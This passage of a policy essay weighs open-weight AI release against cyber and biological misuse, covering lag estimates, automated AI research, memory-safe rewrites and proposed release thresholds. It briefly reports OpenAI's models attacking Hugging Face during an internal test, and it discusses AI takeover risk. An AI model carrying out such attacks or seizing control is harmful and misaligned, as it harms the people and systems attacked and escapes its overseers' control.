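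Much of the disagreement comes from the tasks the testers chose. GLM-5.2 did relatively well on short tasks and worse when planning and carrying out a long attack. On the 32-step attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. This fits Bradley's prediction that closed agents would keep a clear lead in long, unsupervised work. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks and AISI cannot tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or persistence. The networks also had no active defenders, so they were easier targets than a well-protected company.

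Timing matters too, because a model compares best when it is first released. Epoch AI's daily average also includes the weeks before the next open release, when the existing model is falling further behind.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open models do so more aggressively. If so, the shorter estimates understate the lag. They may also understate it because leading companies do not always release their best models, and outsiders cannot measure the lag behind those.

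It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 found them six to ten months behind on cybersecurity, so by its measure the lag has since shrunk to between four and seven months. By Epoch AI's general average, the lag has grown slightly. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate cybersecurity index, within the range AISI reported for the model's predecessor.

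The forecast faced a harder test in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that it could not use its lag estimate to predict whether open models would repeat these gains. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had a similarly strong ability to build complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had limited Mythos Preview to selected users, so they have an interest in how people see an unrestricted rival. But Epoch AI's Firefox test also showed GLM-5.3 building working attacks, so in this case the capability did spread, in about five months.

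### Whether automated research will widen the gap

Bradley's other reason for caution about diffusion is the "automated researcher", an AI system that can do AI research. In AI Pathways he explained that leading laboratories already had more ideas for experiments than chips to run them on, so a system that only produced more ideas would add little unless they were better than those of the average researcher there. He expected the first gains to come from engineering, such as writing the code for experiments and making it run faster. Those gains might speed up research only once, or each improved system might help build the next, and the pace would keep rising. He did not know which would happen, but he warned that laboratories only about six months apart could end up with a "dramatically larger capability differential".

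The best public evidence about the pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate is based on scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

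It is unclear how far this confirms Bradley's worry. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". Bradley had expected the first fully automated prototypes by the end of 2025, which looks early. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

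Faster progress at the frontier can affect open models in two ways. In an invented example, the leading company gains two points a month on an ability index, and the best open model is four months, or eight points, behind. The leader then doubles its pace to four points a month.

If open developers copy each advance with the same delay as before, the lag stays at four months, but the gap in ability grows to 16 points. If they instead continue at their old pace, they gain 24 points over the next year while the leader gains 48. The gap then reaches 32 points, and the lag doubles to eight months.

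In the first case, AI becomes able to do tasks of fixed difficulty sooner, so those abilities only spread earlier. In contests between attackers and defenders, the first case gives an advantage to whoever can use the closed models. The second case would slow diffusion relative to the frontier and make Bradley's forecast less useful as a guide to the next few years. The lag estimates so far look more like the first case, though they may miss a widening lead if companies keep their best models for internal use. Open developers can also use AI in their own research and distil from any stronger model whose outputs they can get.

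### Making software harder to attack

If capable models will reach attackers sooner or later, one response is to leave fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit. *The Great Refactor*, which Bradley and Girish Sastry wrote for the Institute for Progress, proposes this for software. Their plan would help whether an attacker used a downloaded model, a closed one or none, though they do not discuss open-weight models. In the 2023 risk formula, it would reduce vulnerability.

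The plan concerns memory safety. Programs written in the older languages C and C++ can read or write parts of a computer's memory that they should not, and attackers exploit these errors to steal data or take over machines. Bradley and Sastry cite estimates that such errors account for around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. One such vulnerability, Heartbleed, affected at least half a million servers in 2014, when five core developers maintained the software that contained it. The newer language Rust prevents most of these errors by checking how a program uses memory before it runs. Rewriting old code in Rust used to take experts years, but Bradley and Sastry argue that AI can now do most of the translation, leaving people mainly to review it.

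They want a temporary non-profit organisation to rewrite 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million. They estimate that this would save $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, at a cost of $4.8 million each time, and that every vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. The average vulnerability would then cost about $27,000, so savings of $2 billion imply roughly 74,000 memory errors, or one in every 1,350 lines. This may be too many for code that people have used and repaired for decades. But if the true number were a tenth as high, the savings would still be twice the cost.

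In one precedent, Google cut memory errors from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that attackers would turn to other methods, such as tricking employees, and that tests may fail to catch a faulty translation. They add that safer code protects nobody until people install it, and that essential services often run outdated software.

The Firefox test shows how serious the last problem is. GLM-5.3 worked out its attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, so it did not have to discover the flaws itself. Every fix published before delivery now gives attackers a hint. Rewriting the code avoids this because the errors it removes need no later fix. But the rewriting would take three to five years, and open models have been matching the frontier in months, so for much of that time attackers would have capable models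 while most of the old code was still in use.

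## Where a limit on release should sit: Bradley, advocates of openness and advocates of restriction

Developers could hold some models back if attackers may have capable models before defenders have repaired much of their software. A release threshold is the level of capability or risk above which a developer should not publish a model's weights, or should publish them only under certain conditions. Bradley proposes no threshold in the 2023 paper, his two AI Pathways essays or *The Great Refactor*, though he may have been more specific on X.

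Chan and colleagues come closest. They ask for research into when the hazards will appear and how to reduce them. They also note that the burden of testing modified models depends on where the "evaluation threshold" for capabilities or compute is set. But that threshold only determines which models need testing, so a model could exceed it, pass the tests and still be released to the public.

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training. But it has become a poorer guide to danger as developers have learned to reach the same ability with far less computation. A capability threshold measures more directly what people fear, but it depends on slow tests that can miss abilities fine-tuning would bring out.

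Any position on release thresholds attributed to Bradley is therefore an inference. The 2023 argument suggests a capability threshold, because it focuses on what a fine-tuned model could help a small group do. His forecast that capabilities will spread suggests that any threshold would work only for a while. Someone who held both views might withhold a model to give defenders time for a particular task, without expecting to contain the capability permanently.

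### The open letter of July 2026

The question became a public dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the dispute to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models. Parts of the Trump administration were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. On July 24, Microsoft, Nvidia and 23 other organisations published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Google and OpenAI later signed too, and PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* puts the number of signatories at 77. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

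Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post that the company had "never advocated for a ban". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses.

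So neither side was defending a ban, but they differed over when the government should step in. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory tests before release, when there may be no harm to demonstrate yet.

### Open by default

Ben Brooks makes the fullest argument for openness in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He used to lead public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce.

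Anyone who wants a restriction must therefore show how confident they are in their estimate of the risk, since a figure from a controlled trial deserves more weight than a guess of the same size. They must also consider what others could do to prevent harm. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, banks can block payments and security firms can fix software flaws. If screening would stop most amateur biological attacks, withholding a model would give up its benefits for little extra safety.

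Brooks also argues that apparently neutral rules favour closed models. A closed developer can comply with liability or export rules because it controls who uses its model, but an open developer cannot control what strangers do with their copies. Exempting small models helps only those under the size limit, and he wants open models at the frontier.

Even so, he would accept a good deal of scrutiny. If necessary, governments could require the developer to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with CAISI or AISI, and explain its decision in writing. Amodei asks for something similar, but in Brooks's version the developer still decides whether to release the model.

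Some of Brooks's evidence is out of date. He wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", which is hard to defend for cyberattacks after the NCSC's report of autumn 2026. But the NCSC also thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Brooks would count that as a cheaper measure, though it may not be cheap for a clinic with no security staff.

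Lambert (2026), in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, defended open models after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Critics feared that the world's software would not be ready when an open-weight equivalent appeared. Lambert replied that they were basing one broad policy on a collection of unknowns, and that the policy could leave defenders less prepared. The critics were right to expect an equivalent soon, as GLM-5.3 showed. It is less clear that defenders would have been safer without open models, because defenders use open models too.

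Attackers also need hardware and skill to make much use of the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, therefore predicts that misuse of the largest models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But it also describes how one professional team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model, so that other people only have to run it.

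### Why some want to hold weights back

Advocates of restriction start from the fact that release is permanent and most safeguards are easy to remove. Waiting also has drawbacks, but a developer that waits can still release the model later.

Amodei adds that models may not help attackers and defenders equally. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help people turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', which makes sense for software. Against a new virus, defenders also need clinical trials and factories, which a model cannot supply.

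Bradley would therefore test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He does not define "sufficiently capable" or explain what should happen to a model that fails, so his proposal sets no threshold for release. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if open competitors faced more obstacles, though its own models would have to undergo the same tests.

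Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues independently for allowing some restriction. He says no law can both let people publish any open model they like, whatever the government concludes about it, and deal with catastrophic risks. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a complete exemption, which Brooks does not. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that the decision to release a model currently rests entirely on each developer's judgement, with no shared standards.

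Restrictions can also miss their target. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide after an export-control order, because it could not practically enforce a rule about users' nationality on a shared cloud service. The company protested that other models already offered the same capability. The Next Web points out that defenders of open weights made the same argument a month later when they said that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules.

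### Red lines, stages and fixed delays

Some proposals fall between these positions and would allow developers to publish weights only under certain conditions. Z.ai and Concordia AI sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, with documentation and basic safety practices. It should release a yellow model in stages or only to vetted users. It should suspend the release of a red model, meaning one that crosses a red line in an area such as biological threats or cyberattacks.

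They recommend a lower capability threshold for open models than for closed ones. Testers can judge a closed model with the company's filters and monitoring in place, but they should judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-funded group could make from it. The same model could therefore fall into different zones depending on whether its company plans to publish the weights.

The threshold also depends on how well society can withstand harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish in March might be acceptable in December if hospitals have repaired their systems by then. A changing threshold fits Bradley's work better than a permanent limit, though he has not said so. If *The Great Refactor* succeeded, developers could safely publish models with more hacking ability than they can now.

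However, Z.ai and Concordia AI rely on a "holistic judgment" of all these factors, which is hard for an outsider to check. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners examined it first, more users then got access through a service, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The published model could still build working attacks on Firefox. Perhaps Z.ai had good reason to think defenders could cope, but it was judging its own product. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes instead that safety institutes and other outside experts define the thresholds and that governments enforce the rules.

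A fixed delay requires less agreement about danger. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a pre-release process of set length because red tape and lobbying could stall an open-ended one. Developers would know when they could publish, and defenders would know how long they had to prepare. But models that can design new weapons of mass destruction, which the post says almost everyone agrees call for great care, would still need a red line, because a delay alone would eventually allow every model to be released.

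### How much a release adds

One experiment could change minds on several sides. Researchers could randomly assign novices to use a fine-tuned open model, a closed model with its safeguards on, or only a search engine, and ask them to attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a pathogen. If the group with the open model did far better than the others, Brooks would have to show that DNA screening or some other cheap measure could remove the added risk. If the groups did equally well, Amodei would have little reason to withhold the model on biological grounds, since he says testing should settle the question.

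The 2023 paper is consistent with either result. Chan and colleagues cite Michael Montague's argument that the hard part of a biological attack is testing for an agent that spreads, and that this seems to be orders of magnitude harder than making one. If he is right, novices could do well on the synthesis tasks and still be far from able to cause a pandemic. For cyberattacks, the useful evidence would be how many attackers depend on downloaded models, which the NCSC did not report.

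Even a large added risk would not settle for everyone whether a model should be released. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if no such models were open. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, so a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people would produce the same number.

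Despite this estimate, the analysis gives more weight to the risk that AI systems take control from humans, which could kill most people or everyone. Open models could reduce that risk by helping safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI. Of the about 8 billion people alive, 100,000 is one in 80,000. If a takeover killed everyone, a year of open release would break even by lowering the probability of a takeover by one in 80,000.

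Nobody can measure a change that small. If open release instead raised the probability of a takeover by the same amount, perhaps by making companies race harder, expected deaths would double. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether openness helps or hurts on balance, which is currently a matter of judgement. The number of deaths from misuse is easier to influence. According to *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, much better screening of DNA orders would lower it, and the risk would disappear at some much higher level of biodefence.

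Bradley has not published a comparable estimate, and the 2023 paper does not weigh the benefits it lists against the hazard.

### How much time withholding buys

Chan and colleagues discuss delay in reply to the objection that falling training costs will spread every capability anyway. They start from a reported cost of $100 million to train GPT-4 and suppose the cost halves every nine months. The cost would then take about 17 halvings, or 12 years, to fall to $1,000. In that time, society could develop antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, or strengthen liability rules.

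But 12 years is how long a small group would wait before it could afford to train such a model itself. It would have to wait that long only if nobody published a comparable model. When several companies publish weights, one company that withholds its own delays the group only until the next release.

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in month 0. One open developer matches it in month 5 and another in month 8, and each normally publishes its model immediately.

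| Who holds back | When weights first become available | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 5 | None |
| The first open developer, permanently | Month 8 | 3 months |
| The first open developer, for four months | Month 8 | 3 months |
| Both open developers, for four months each | Month 9 | 4 months |
| Both open developers, permanently | When a third one catches up | Unknown |

In the third row, the first developer could publish in month 9, but the second has already published by then. Delaying only the first developer for longer would gain no more time. That would take a rule that also covers the second developer, which may be in another country. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because that is also in its interest.

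How much a three-month delay helps depends on what defenders need to do. If they start in month 0 and can repair a particular flaw everywhere by month 7, the first developer's restraint removes two months of exposure to the open model. The rewriting project that Bradley and Sastry propose would take at least three years. If it also started in month 0 and took exactly three years, restraint would reduce the exposure from 31 months to 28. Defenders who rely on open models would also wait three months longer for them, and attackers might find other ways to use the closed model.

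Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, told 80,000 Hours that an open model that stayed four months behind the frontier would put Americans "on a clock for every defensive operation". Any dangerous ability at the frontier would be available to everyone four months later. In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that open models will eventually pose the risks that frontier models pose now unless somebody intervenes. Bradley's forecast is similar.

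Advocates of openness would have more reason to accept delays if defenders repeatedly finished important repairs during them, or if the main Chinese developers agreed to the same rule. Advocates of restriction should expect less from delays if repairs keep taking years to reach hospitals and water companies. If Bradley's forecast is right, the time between the first open release and the second matters more than how far open models lag behind the best closed ones, because it limits what one developer can achieve by waiting.

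### Who controls the strongest models

Some supporters of open weights worry less about misuse than about depending on a few companies. Brooks calls this "digital feudalism", in which people would automate their work with tools they could rent but never inspect or own. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly compares users with their own models to free yeomen and users of company services to serfs, but acknowledges that open weights remove a way of stopping criminals. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* raises the question of why people outside the United States should let one American company or government control their access to AI.

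The June export order gives some support to this worry. Anthropic's customers around the world lost access to two models because of a decision they had no part in. Nobody could have switched off copies running on the customers' own machines.

The letter's signatories add that a few closed models are "single points of failure" that people can breach or misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* makes a related point about July's attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's own models carried out the attack during an internal test, and no open weights were involved. The attack shows that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, but it is weaker evidence for publishing such a model, since people could then run it in thousands of places with even less supervision.

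Amodei is mainly concerned about a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds the strongest models and uses them for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret. He would restrict chip sales to China and deter large-scale distillation of American models.

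In his solo essays, Bradley is closer to Amodei than to Brooks on this question. He favours protecting companies' weights from theft and sees compute as the key American advantage over China. Yet the 2023 paper he co-signed warns of "unsustainable power differentials" between those who have direct access to the best models and those who don't. In AI Pathways, he suggests that laboratories give the White House science office statistics on how fast AI is speeding up their research. Officials would learn more about what closed laboratories can do, but the public would gain no control over the models.

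More cases like the June order would strengthen the argument for owning a copy. The argument would weaken if open models kept coming from a handful of companies that could stop publishing at any time, a possibility Brooks himself raises. Published weights would also give ordinary users much more independence if a capable agent could run on a single chip.
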